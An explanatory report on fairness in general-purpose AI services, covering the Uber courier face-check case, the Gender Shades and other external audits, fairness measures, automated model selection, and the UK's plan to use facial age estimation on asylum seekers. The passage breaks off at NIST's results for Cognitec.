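# Fairness of general-purpose AI services across deployment contexts and user groups

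## How one AI service comes to serve many settings, and what fairness means there

A general-purpose AI service is an AI capability that one organisation, the provider, builds and offers in the same form to many others, for uses it does not fully know. Companies sell face matching, speech transcription, text scoring, risk prediction and language models this way. A customer is an organisation that builds the service into its own product or decision process, called the downstream system. A user is someone who types or speaks to that system. An affected person is anyone about whom somebody uses the system's output. Affected people may never use the system themselves; a loan applicant, for example, does not usually use the software that scores her.

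Fairness here means, roughly, that no group of people gets worse service or worse decisions without good reason. Researchers define this precisely in several competing ways, and which definition matters depends on the deployment context, meaning the place, purpose, population, input quality and rules under which a customer uses the service.

### From a courier's phone to the provider's model and back

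Uber is one such customer. It wanted to check that the person logged into its app was the registered driver or courier, and for the comparison of faces it turned to Microsoft's Face API. (An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

Uber's app asks a courier for a selfie and sends it to Microsoft, where one function finds the face and another compares it with a previously verified face, then returns a confidence score that the two belong to the same person. Uber's engineers write that they choose what to do with the score, such as asking for another selfie. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, write that the provider usually checks the customer's credentials, runs the model, sends back the result and bills for the call.

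Uber designed everything that happens after the score. The Employment Tribunals' judgment *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) gives Uber's description of the process for British couriers. A courier chose between a computer check and a human one. If the computer found a mismatch, the selfie went to three human reviewers. A second recorded failure led to deactivation unless the courier won an appeal.

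| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Courier (user and affected person) | The request for a selfie, and Uber's messages | The photograph, the choice of computer or human check, whether to appeal |
| Uber (customer) | Both photographs, the score, the courier's history and complaints | The score needed to pass, the human review, the penalty |
| Microsoft (provider) | The images sent, the time and account of each call, the score returned | The model, its training data, the terms of use |

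Microsoft does not find out from a call whether the courier really was the account holder or whether he lost work afterwards. Uber can find out both, but it cannot retrain the model.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, lost his account on 30 April 2021. Uber told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs. He replied that the algorithm seemed racist and asked for a human to compare the pictures. When he brought a discrimination claim, Uber gave a different explanation. It said he had gone through 43 checks in under eight months and had passed all 36 that he chose to have done by computer. Human reviewers had failed him once, in December 2020. Uber said it deactivated the account after log-ins the following April suggested that two people were sharing it. It later recovered the December selfie and decided that it probably did show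 him, though the image was dark. The support staff who had answered his messages had no access to the verification records.

Uber restored the account in September 2021 and settled the case in 2024, before a tribunal had tried the claim, so nobody has established whether the software or the reviewers treated him worse because of his race. BBC News reported in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* that Microsoft had admitted that its facial recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities. That makes his suspicion reasonable but doesn't confirm it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped to fund the case. It complained in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* that Uber had neither told him about the process nor given him an effective way to challenge it. Microsoft now publishes a *Transparency Note*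 on the Face API, but its customers decide whether to share it with the people affected, such as couriers.

Microsoft leaves much of the testing to customers too. *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* advises them to test the system on accurately labelled photographs of people with diverse characteristics, and to adjust the confidence threshold until the balance of errors suits their purpose. A higher threshold lets fewer impostors through but rejects more genuine couriers. Uber reported that more than 99% of drivers in its pilot ultimately passed, and that most mismatches came from unclear profile photos. That average could hide a bad result for a minority. If one driver in ten belonged to some group, nearly 10% of that group could have failed without pulling the total below 99%. Disaggregated evaluation, reporting performance separately for each group,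 would show whether this happened.

In this case the provider, Microsoft, at least knew how Uber was using its service. It publicised the arrangement in *How Uber is using driver selfies to enhance security*, including the risk that a mismatch could temporarily lock a driver out of the account. It is unusual for a provider to know this much. Javadi and colleagues describe providers as fairly "hands-off" about how customers use what they buy, and point out that one customer might use an object-recognition service in a warehouse while another uses it for video surveillance.

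### How much control the customer keeps

*Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sorts "AI as a service" into three types, each giving the customer less control than the one before.

With an automated model-building platform (AutoML), the customer brings its own data, picks the column to predict and limits the training time, and the platform does the rest. The customer therefore controls who is in the training data but often little else, and some platforms show the customer only the most accurate model.

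An AI API gives customers access to a finished model for a fee per use. Most of these APIs perform general tasks on images, speech, text or business data, and Uber's face check is a typical example. Customers control the input and how the output is used, but have little or no say over the model.

A fully managed service performs an entire task, such as screening job candidates or reading medical scans, and may chain several models together behind the provider's own interface. The customer needs almost no technical skill but has almost no control over the service. Researchers can pay to test many AI APIs, but providers of managed services often show outsiders only a restricted demonstration.

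The types overlap at the edges. Some vision services, for instance, let a customer partly tailor a pre-built model.

Lewicki and colleagues excluded large language models but allowed that some of their points might apply to them. Those models now fill the same role on a larger scale. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which a few developers provide models and APIs that downstream firms adapt and use. They started from 36 model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Because the search began with the big providers, the map is densest around them and does not cover the whole market. Legal assistants are a familiar example of adapted models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites Harvey and Thomson Reuters as companies that adapt a general model with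 their own data and expertise and sell the result.

A language model seems easier to adjust than a face-matching API because the customer can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or write instructions into the prompt. These adjustments may not remove a bias, however. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four models, all released before 2025, sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun. They recorded how much more often each model picked an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first from the model's own word probabilities and then with task instructions in the prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of skews correlated at 0.94 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match.

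A high correlation means that the same jobs are skewed in the same direction before and after adaptation, though the size of the skew can change. In the largest Llama model, for example, the average skew fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and none of the corrective prompts they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. Earlier studies, mostly of fine-tuned models of an older design, had found little link between bias in the original model and bias in the adapted one. The method of adaptation may matter, but those studies also used different measures for the original and adapted models, which could have hidden a link.

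Customers are also affected by providers' choices that they cannot see. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports that building a model to satisfy one definition of fairness changes the customer's trade-off between performance and fairness, even if the customer uses a different definition. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), firms in AI supply chains often document little of what they depend on.

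### Where bias enters

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) think "biased data", a common explanation for unfair results, is too broad a phrase to act on. They give the example of two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. The other has a model that rates too few women as suitable job candidates, but collecting more women's records changes nothing, because the model learned from ratings that people had assigned, and those ratings were a poor guide to who was qualified.

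The first engineer's case was one of representation bias, which means worse performance for groups that are scarce or missing in the data. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, long a standard dataset for training image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In 2017, researchers found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on some categories, including "bridegroom", when the photographs came from countries such as Pakistan or India.

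Her colleague's problem was measurement bias, which occurs when the quantity predicted is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, especially for some groups. Policing software has this problem when it uses arrests to measure crime, because the same amount of crime produces more arrests where police patrol more heavily.

Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, levels of HbA1c, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model for predicting diabetes complications may therefore not suit any group especially well, even if the data represents every group equally.

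Evaluation bias is a fault in the test. In two benchmark collections for face analysis from the 2010s, darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A system that misclassified all of them could still have scored above 92% on either.

Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something other than its intended purpose. For example, developers built and tested tools to predict reoffending, but some courts have used them to help decide the length of a sentence.

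Suresh and Guttag also list historical bias, in which accurate data reflect a problem in the world. For example, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women in 2018, and someone has to decide whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that proportion. A later version of their list adds learning bias, in which modelling choices widen the gaps between groups. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies this version to voice identification.

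A company that builds its own system can look for these faults within one project, but when AI is sold as a service, they are split between the provider and the customer. The customer of an AI API cannot cure representation bias because it does not hold the training data, and the provider cannot easily prevent deployment bias because it does not see how the service is used. Either could catch evaluation bias if it had labelled examples from the right people. Distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a system was built or tested and the data it processes in use, is close to normal for these services. Suresh and Guttag remark that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and a provider sells to customers in both cities.

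The resulting harm takes different forms. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a service works less well for one group. Lewicki and colleagues cite object-recognition services that were worse at identifying household goods common in low-income communities. An allocative harm occurs when a group loses opportunities or resources because of the output, as when a lender wrongly turns applicants down. A representational harm demeans or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records more often when people searched for African American names. One failure can cause more than one kind of harm. A face check that works poorly for some couriers is an irritation while they can retake the picture, but it becomes an allocative harm when they lose shifts because of it.

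### Five measures from one table

In this example with invented counts, a lender tests a risk-scoring service it has bought on 2,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows. The service gives each person either a 60% or a 10% chance of missing payments, and the lender plans to refuse loans to everyone who scores 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60%, missed payments | 120 | 360 |
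| Scored 60%, paid on time | 80 | 240 |
| Scored 10%, missed payments | 80 | 40 |
| Scored 10%, paid on time | 720 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the system picks out, in this case for refusal. It is 20% in group A (200 of 1,000) and 60% in group B.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people who paid on time that the lender would have refused. It is 80 of 800 in group A, or 10%, and 240 of 600 in group B, or 40%.

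The *false negative rate* is the share the lender would have accepted among people who missed payments. It is 40% in group A (80 of 200) and 10% in group B (40 of 400).

*Positive predictive value* is the share of refusals that were correct. It is 60% in both groups (120 of 200 refusals in group A and 360 of 600 in group B).

*Calibration* applies the same check to every score. In each group, 60% of the people scored at 60% missed payments, as did 10% of those scored at 10% (80 of 800 in one group and 40 of 400 in the other), so the score is calibrated for both groups.

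The lender can truthfully say that a score of 60% means the same thing for every applicant. A reliable payer in group B can also truthfully object that the lender refuses reliable payers in her group at four times the rate of those in group A. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) notes that real-world systems cannot satisfy several such measures at once, so somebody has to decide which error matters more. The answer depends on the use and on who is asked. Suresh and Guttag observe that a police force may care most about missing dangerous people, while the communities it polices may care most about wrongful suspicion.

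All five measures need a yes-or-no decision or a score, and all but the selection rate also need a known outcome to check it against. A chatbot's advice often has neither, so researchers often use a counterfactual test, in which they change only a sign of group membership, such as a name or dialect, and compare the outputs.

### The argument against one size for all

Lewicki and colleagues hold that the generic service and the contextual nature of fairness are at odds. In premises, their argument runs like this:

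1. Whether a system is fair depends on its deployment context.
2. A provider that sells one service to everybody must fix its training data, its categories and often its measure of fairness before it knows those contexts.
3. The contexts differ so much that no single set of choices suits them all, and customers cannot repair every mismatch themselves.
4. So the service will treat some people badly in some contexts.

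The lender's table makes the first premise hard to deny. Hiring software illustrates the second. A review of companies selling automated job assessments found that every one that made concrete claims about fairness relied on the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Most of those companies were American, so the choice made sense in their home market. But they also had customers in Britain and the European Union, where neither statute nor case law contains an equivalent rule.

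The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the easiest to dispute. Anthis and colleagues support it for language models with the example of gender. A bank may want a model to ignore an applicant's gender when it assesses a loan. A doctor may need the same model to take sex or pregnancy into account, and someone drafting an email about a dispute at work may need it to understand who is a man and who is a woman. Removing this information for the bank would make the model worse for the other two uses. Combining services raises a further problem. If a company feeds one provider's transcripts into another provider's scoring model, the combined system may still be unfair even if each service passed its own fairness test.

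Customers can, however, move a threshold, add human review, test the service on their own population or buy something else. Providers can refuse uses they have not tested, which Lewicki and colleagues themselves suggest exploring. Some faults matter in every setting, and when a provider fixes one of those, every customer benefits at once. Without the service, a small firm might build its own model, which might well be worse for the same people, and the argument includes no comparison of the two.

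The argument supports only the conclusion that some contexts will go badly, not how many or how badly. It would hold whether one customer in ten thousand were affected or most were. Lewicki and colleagues tested a few commercial services, but they call the results a snapshot and report that researchers know little about who buys these services or how customers use them. Anthis and colleagues did not derive their claims mathematically, and they leave open how close a real system could come to satisfying the measures it cannot fully satisfy. Finding out how many customers are affected requires testing particular services on particular people.

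## Cloud face analysis and automated model building, tested from outside

Researchers can test an AI API without the provider's help by paying for access, sending in photographs for which they already know the right answers, and counting the mistakes. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru did this for *Gender Shades* (2018) with three services that labelled a face as male or female: Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition, and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. None of the companies' documentation gave an error rate for this function on a standard test or described the training photographs.

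### A test set of parliamentarians

The test needed many people from every group, which existing face collections lacked. In the two collections mentioned earlier, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Members of parliament are public figures, and their governments post their photographs under permissive licences. Nearly all the darker-skinned faces came from Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, and most of the lighter-skinned ones came from Finland, Iceland and Sweden. All six countries had a high proportion of women in parliament.

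The researchers sorted the faces by skin type rather than race. People who identify as Black in the United States have many skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries. Skin type is also closer to what a camera records, and default camera settings tend to suit lighter skin. A dermatologist graded each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They labeled gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the services.

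Then they grouped the results by skin type and gender together. A problem specific to darker-skinned women would be diluted in the results for all women, which include lighter-skinned women, and in the results for all darker-skinned people, which include men.

| Share of faces labelled wrongly, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
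| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, but roughly 70% of its errors were on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set. The error rate for this group was 20.8%, which accounts for about 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points.

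The African portraits were on average worse photographs, which could explain the errors. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and of good resolution, and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors in that group means little. The lack of errors among darker-skinned men is more informative, because there were about 190 of them. If poor photographs of dark skin were the whole explanation, the service should have mislabelled some of those men too.

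Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may be correlated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the training data. This would be representation bias, but only the companies could have checked this explanation.

The audit measured a quality-of-service harm but did not examine how the labels affected customers' products. A shop that used IBM's labels to count its female visitors, for example, would probably have missed about a third of the darker-skinned women. The shop could not have corrected this by adjusting the threshold between "male" and "female", because none of the three services let customers change it.

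### What the companies changed

The three companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. All of them released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and a small face-recognition firm called Kairos.

| Darker-skinned women labelled wrongly | May 2017 | August 2018 |
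|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The improvement for darker-skinned women did not make the services less accurate for other people. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three named companies, and the error rate for lighter-skinned men, already close to zero, did not rise.

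Amazon and Kairos made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, yet their results for darker-skinned women resembled those of the other companies a year earlier. This suggests that being named in the first audit made a difference. General awareness of the problem was evidently not enough, since Kairos's founder had responded publicly to that audit. But the comparison is weaker than an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving. Raji and Buolamwini did not choose the two companies at random, and picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its face recognition to police.

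IBM's own figures show how much an error rate depends on which answers the tester counts. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, compared with the auditors' 17%. IBM counted only answers in which its model was more than 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every label the service returned. But the auditors left out faces that a service failed to detect, so frequent failures to detect darker faces would not have raised its error rate.

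### How an average hides older people

Gender Shades split people by two characteristics, but a service may fail along a third. Lewicki and colleagues tested four services that estimate a person's age from a photograph, sold by Amazon, Baidu, Face++ and Microsoft. They measured the average error in years, ignoring whether the guess was too high or too low. Split by race, the results looked fairly even. Then they split each race group at age 60. These are Amazon's figures:

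| Average error in years | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 8.39 | 9.21 | 7.85 | 7.20 |
| Under 60 | 4.87 | 6.31 | 4.70 | 5.34 |
| 60 and over | 19.98 | 18.50 | 15.66 | 16.75 |

The first column shows how a single average can conceal an error of 20 years. For 4.87 and 19.98 to average out at 8.39, about 23% of the Asian faces must have belonged to people aged 60 or over. So, for every 100 Asian faces:

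1. The 77 younger people contribute 77 × 4.87, or about 375 years of error.
2. The 23 older people contribute 23 × 19.98, or about 460 years, which is more than all the younger people together.
3. The total is about 835 years. Divided by 100 faces, this gives an average of 8.4 years, which describes neither group.

The average error also depends on who is in the test. If 5% of the people tested had been older, instead of 23%, the same service would have scored a much better 5.6 years. Comparing race groups does not reveal the problem, because each group includes both younger and older people, so the large errors for older people are averaged in with the rest.

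Microsoft's and Baidu's services also did much worse on older people. Face++ did better on older white people. It was off by 7.0 years for those over 60 and by 9.1 for those under 60. These figures come from Lewicki and colleagues' own table, though they write that all four services did much worse on older people. Face++ was weak on children under 15, with an average error of 13.6 years for white children, 13.1 for Black children and 11.4 for Indian children, but only 3.2 for Asian children.

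Face++'s home market does not seem to explain its errors, since Baidu is also Chinese and its average error for children was below 3.5 years in every race group. The experiment does not show the cause. An error of 13 years for a child might be acceptable to a customer choosing advertisements, but not to a government deciding whether an asylum seeker is a minor.

Lewicki and colleagues draw the general lesson that there is no agreed point at which a provider has checked enough groups. They could equally have compared people with and without glasses, headwear or facial tattoos. That is true, but it does not excuse a provider for missing the obvious groups. Age is a legally protected characteristic in many places, and it is an especially natural split to test in a service that estimates age.

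### Soap in Nepal and soap in Britain

Providers of object recognition have to assume what ordinary objects look like. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested the services that Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM were selling in February 2019, along with one model trained on public data. Their photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries, with each family's monthly income recorded. They counted an answer as correct if a human judge thought any of a system's top five labels matched the object.

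All six systems were more accurate for richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. Average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. IBM's labels for soap included "toiletry" and "soap dispenser" in a British home, but "food" and "turmeric" in a Nepali one. Blind people use apps built on this technology to identify objects, so these errors could make such apps least useful in the poorest homes.

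DeVries and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is the geographical skew of ImageNet, noted earlier, which they also found in two other large photograph collections, COCO and OpenImages. The second is that the makers of such collections usually found their pictures by searching the web in English. A search for "wedding" in Hindi brings up quite different scenes from one in English, and some objects have no English name to search for.

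Part of the measured gap may come from the test itself. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" if the family sleeps on it, and a clay pot under "refrigerator" if it keeps food cool. A model can be marked wrong for correctly identifying a straw mat. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the collection and found that, on average, the original topic did not match the object in about 38% of pictures. They replaced names with functions, so "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. With CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that scores how well a text fits a picture, this reduced the gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points.

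However, better wording can't help much with objects that the datasets leave out. Only eight of the 100 rarest objects in the relabelled collection, which include the calabash, are in ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 categories.

The gap has outlasted the services of 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model from Meta that other developers can build into their own systems, and includes accuracy by household income and region:

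| Accuracy | Low income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 (earlier model) | 59.7% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 (earlier model) | 67.4% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

Accuracy rose most for poor households, by about 10 points between the oldest model and the newest, and the gap with rich households shrank from 27 points to 21. Even so, the newest model is much less accurate for poor households than the oldest was for rich ones. The test differs from the one DeVries and colleagues used, so these figures do not show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2019.

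DeVries and colleagues proposed training in many languages as one remedy. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a Google image-and-text model trained this way, on data that the developers also filtered to reduce gender bias. The filtering appears to have reduced it. The older model matched random pictures with "men" rather than "women" 85.5% of the time, and the new one did so 57.3% of the time. Average accuracy on Dollar Street also rose, from 52.1% to 55.2%, but when the developers broke the results down by income, they found very minor benefits over the older model or none.

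None of these tests covers the large chat models to which many people now show their photographs, and those may do better.

### When a platform picks the model

In automated model building, the customer supplies the data, so the provider's assumptions about faces or soap no longer apply. The provider instead assumes that the best model is the most accurate one.

Microsoft's Azure platform trains many candidate models on a customer's data, ranks them by a measure of predictive performance and marks the top-ranked one. Lewicki and colleagues ran it on three datasets that fairness researchers often use. Adult contains US census records and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit contains records of 1,000 loan applicants and is used to classify them as good or bad risks. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend.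 The researchers compared the candidate models' accuracy with their gaps in selection rates between groups defined by age, race or sex.

The platform's top-ranked model often had a wider gap between groups than another candidate that was only slightly less accurate. The difference reached 12% on the German data divided by sex.

In a hypothetical example, a bank could use either of two models. Model A is 76.0% accurate and approves 80% of men and 65% of women. Model B is 75.5% accurate and approves 78% of men and 74% of women. A platform that ranks by accuracy puts A first. If the bank can see both models, it can decide whether the extra half point of accuracy justifies a gap of 15 points instead of 4. If the platform provides only model A, the bank can still measure the 15-point gap, but it can't know that B existed or was only half a point less accurate. It may conclude that any accurate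 model would have a similar gap.

Azure's customers could look through the other candidate models, but Google's platform returned only the final one. Google's customers could change the data and train again, but the platform would again select a model without accounting for fairness. Repairing the finished model was also difficult, because most platforms did not support the many methods researchers have published for doing so. IBM's supported only one measure of fairness, based on the ratio between groups' selection rates.

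The 12% is imprecise because German Credit is small enough for chance to move such a gap by several points. When someone picks the fairest of many models on one test, that model's result may also be partly due to chance. Equal selection rates can conflict with calibration, which a lender may have good reason to want. A customer should check the chosen model again on fresh data, using a fairness measure that suits the decision.

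Still, this fault is much easier to fix than the others. Even the provider of a one-size-fits-all service can show every candidate model with its results for each group, because this requires no knowledge of the customer's business.

### What public audits can and cannot repair

Gender Shades is good evidence that public audits can work. It named several competitors at once, gave them time to respond and measured something they could improve. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by more than 90% in a little over a year. The companies could not have trained on the test pictures, because the auditors had not shared them before the second test. They did know how the auditors had built the set and could have collected similar portraits, but that would also help real people with similar faces.

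The improvement may not extend much beyond gender labelling. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry. When the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. So there was still a serious problem with a much more consequential task after the public argument about gender labels. This was not a retest of the products that Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had fixed, so it doesn't show that their fixes failed.

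The gender audits also left out general image tagging. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) sent 597 studio portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts to six tagging services, including those of Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The researchers print the tags for three of the women, one Asian, one Black and one white. Microsoft's service tagged all three "man" and "necktie". Other services' tags included "attractive", "cute" and "athlete".

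An auditor can count wrong gender tags, but the tag "cute" has no correct answer to compare against, so a company has no error rate to reduce. The same is true of the beauty scores that Baidu and Face++ were selling when Lewicki and colleagues examined them. Collecting more varied faces would not make such a score correct, and Lewicki and colleagues think nobody should try to build one.

A company under public pressure can also suppress an embarrassing output without improving the model that produced it. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of a Black software engineer and his friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and promised a solution. Kyriakou and colleagues report that the solution, which came to light in 2018, was to remove the tag. Removing the tag prevented that label from appearing, but it would not make the model better at recognising Black people.

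Data rebalancing, which adds examples of the people a model serves badly, is a more fundamental fix. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all cited more varied data as a way to improve their products, though outsiders could not see what else the companies had changed. Rebalancing works best when someone has already identified the missing group. It can also harm the people it is meant to help. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs whose owners had allowed reuse but had never agreed to face-recognition research. The Google model shows that, for household objects, more varied data can raise average performance and leave the income gap almost unchanged.

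Several providers later withdrew or restricted the services the auditors had tested. In June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its API. Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for a year, then extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. In 2022, Microsoft said it would retire the functions that estimated a person's gender and age, including the gender labels it had greatly improved after 2017. It kept face matching, the function Uber used on its couriers, but required customers to apply for access.

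## Facial age estimation moved from age checks to asylum decisions

Microsoft stopped estimating people's ages, but other companies kept selling the service and their market has grown. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites to check that their visitors are adults, and the regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimation as one way to do this. In a 2026 briefing, POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, lists Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans among the platforms that use the technology. Supermarkets have tried it at self-service tills. The British government now plans to use it at the border on asylum seekers who say they are children and have no papers to prove it.

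### From the till to the border

The software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, and a model estimates the person's age from those numbers. Developers train the model on a huge collection of photographs of people whose ages they know, so that it learns which patterns tend to go with each age. The software does not identify the person. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, acknowledges in *Facial age estimation* (2026), a public guide to the border plan, that even the top systems have a margin of error of about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18.

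Shops and websites work around this by setting a *challenge age* well above the legal limit. If the challenge age is 25, a customer whose estimated age is 25 or more can buy beer, and everyone else has to show identification. The software will wrongly stop many 20-year-olds and a few 35-year-olds, but they only have to show a driving licence. Because these errors do so little harm, the shop can accept many of them in order to sell very little alcohol to children.

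The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test of facial age estimation software. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) presents the results and lists asylum cases alongside alcohol sales and teenage chat rooms as possible uses. A shop customer whose age is in doubt can show a driving licence, but someone who has just crossed the Channel in a small boat usually has no such document, which is the reason for the scan. The alternative to trusting the estimate is a full assessment by social workers.

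Both kinds of error are also serious in asylum decisions. Officials who take children for adults may put them in rooms with adults they don't know, detain them or remove them from the country. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, adds that the young person cannot appeal this first decision and can only ask a court for judicial review. Officials who take adults for children may place them in housing or schools with children.

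The photographs and the people also differ. A customer at a till can step closer and try again. Border officers work under time pressure, photographing new arrivals who may be ill or exhausted from the journey. Suresh and Guttag would call this deployment bias, but classifying the problem doesn't establish how badly the software would perform.

### How the plan developed

Dame Angela Eagle, then minister for border security and asylum, announced the plan in July 2025. In her statement to the UK Parliament, *Age assessment checks* (2025), she said facial age estimation was likely to be the most cost-effective option, and that it would be much quicker than X-rays or MRI scans and involve no medical procedure. She also said the technology was improving as online retailers and social media companies adopted it. She hoped to have it fully in use during 2026.

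Days earlier, the Home Office had disbanded the committee of scientists who advised it on age estimation. Two of them told Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom behind *Asylum by Algorithm* (2026), that nobody had consulted them about the plan. One of the two, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspected that the department closed the committee because its members would have been "quite damning". According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, Cole said officials had considered the members' expertise too specialised to be relevant, although their field was biological growth and ageing.

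The Home Office awarded the contract, worth £322,000 over three years, in May 2026. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* names Akhter Computers, a British IT company, as the main contractor. Its subcontractor Cognitec, a face-recognition company from Dresden, supplies the age estimates. In the guide, published on 29 May, officials schedule testing throughout 2026 and use at the border in 2027.

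Under the current rule, officers treat someone with no proof of age as an adult only if two of them independently find that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest an age "significantly over 18". If officers have doubts but don't both reach that conclusion, they treat the person as a child until a local authority has looked into the case. The software would give officers extra information in doubtful cases, which they could disregard.

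The timetable had not changed by November 2026. In late October, the campaign group Foxglove was still asking supporters to press the Home Secretary for the plan's official impact assessments, which she had refused to publish (*Email Shabana Mahmood*, 2026).

### The Home Office's leaked test

The Home Office had tested seven age-estimation algorithms and written a report on the results by April 2025, three months before Eagle's announcement. It refused a freedom-of-information request for the report, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate. Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy.

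The officials used 2.5 million photographs, mostly from visas and residence permits, with a smaller number showing asylum seekers. They wrote mainly about the best-performing system, which they did not name. It may not have been the Cognitec system that the Home Office later bought, so these figures should not be read as results for that system.

This unnamed system tended to overestimate teenagers' ages, and put the average 17-year-old at over 18. It was less accurate on female faces. Its average error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that for other groups, and for Sub-Saharan African girls under 18 the average error was 4.6 years. An overestimate of that size would put a 14-year-old girl at 18.6. The average counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't show how many girls the system would class as adults, but given the system's general tendency, many of the errors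 were probably overestimates.

Officers would probably use the software most often on sub-Saharan Africans, who were the largest group among the asylum seekers whose ages officials questioned in 2025. Europeans made up less than 2% of those asylum seekers.

The Home Office did the kind of testing that Microsoft advises its customers to do, but it did not publish the results, and the public learned about them only through a leak.

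### NIST's results for Cognitec

The evidence on Cognitec's own software comes from NIST (2026), which tested a new algorithm that the company submitted in April 2026 and published the results as charts. One type of chart shows the share of 16-year-olds whose estimated age was at or above each possible cut-off. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind these charts and looked up the share for a cut-off of 18.

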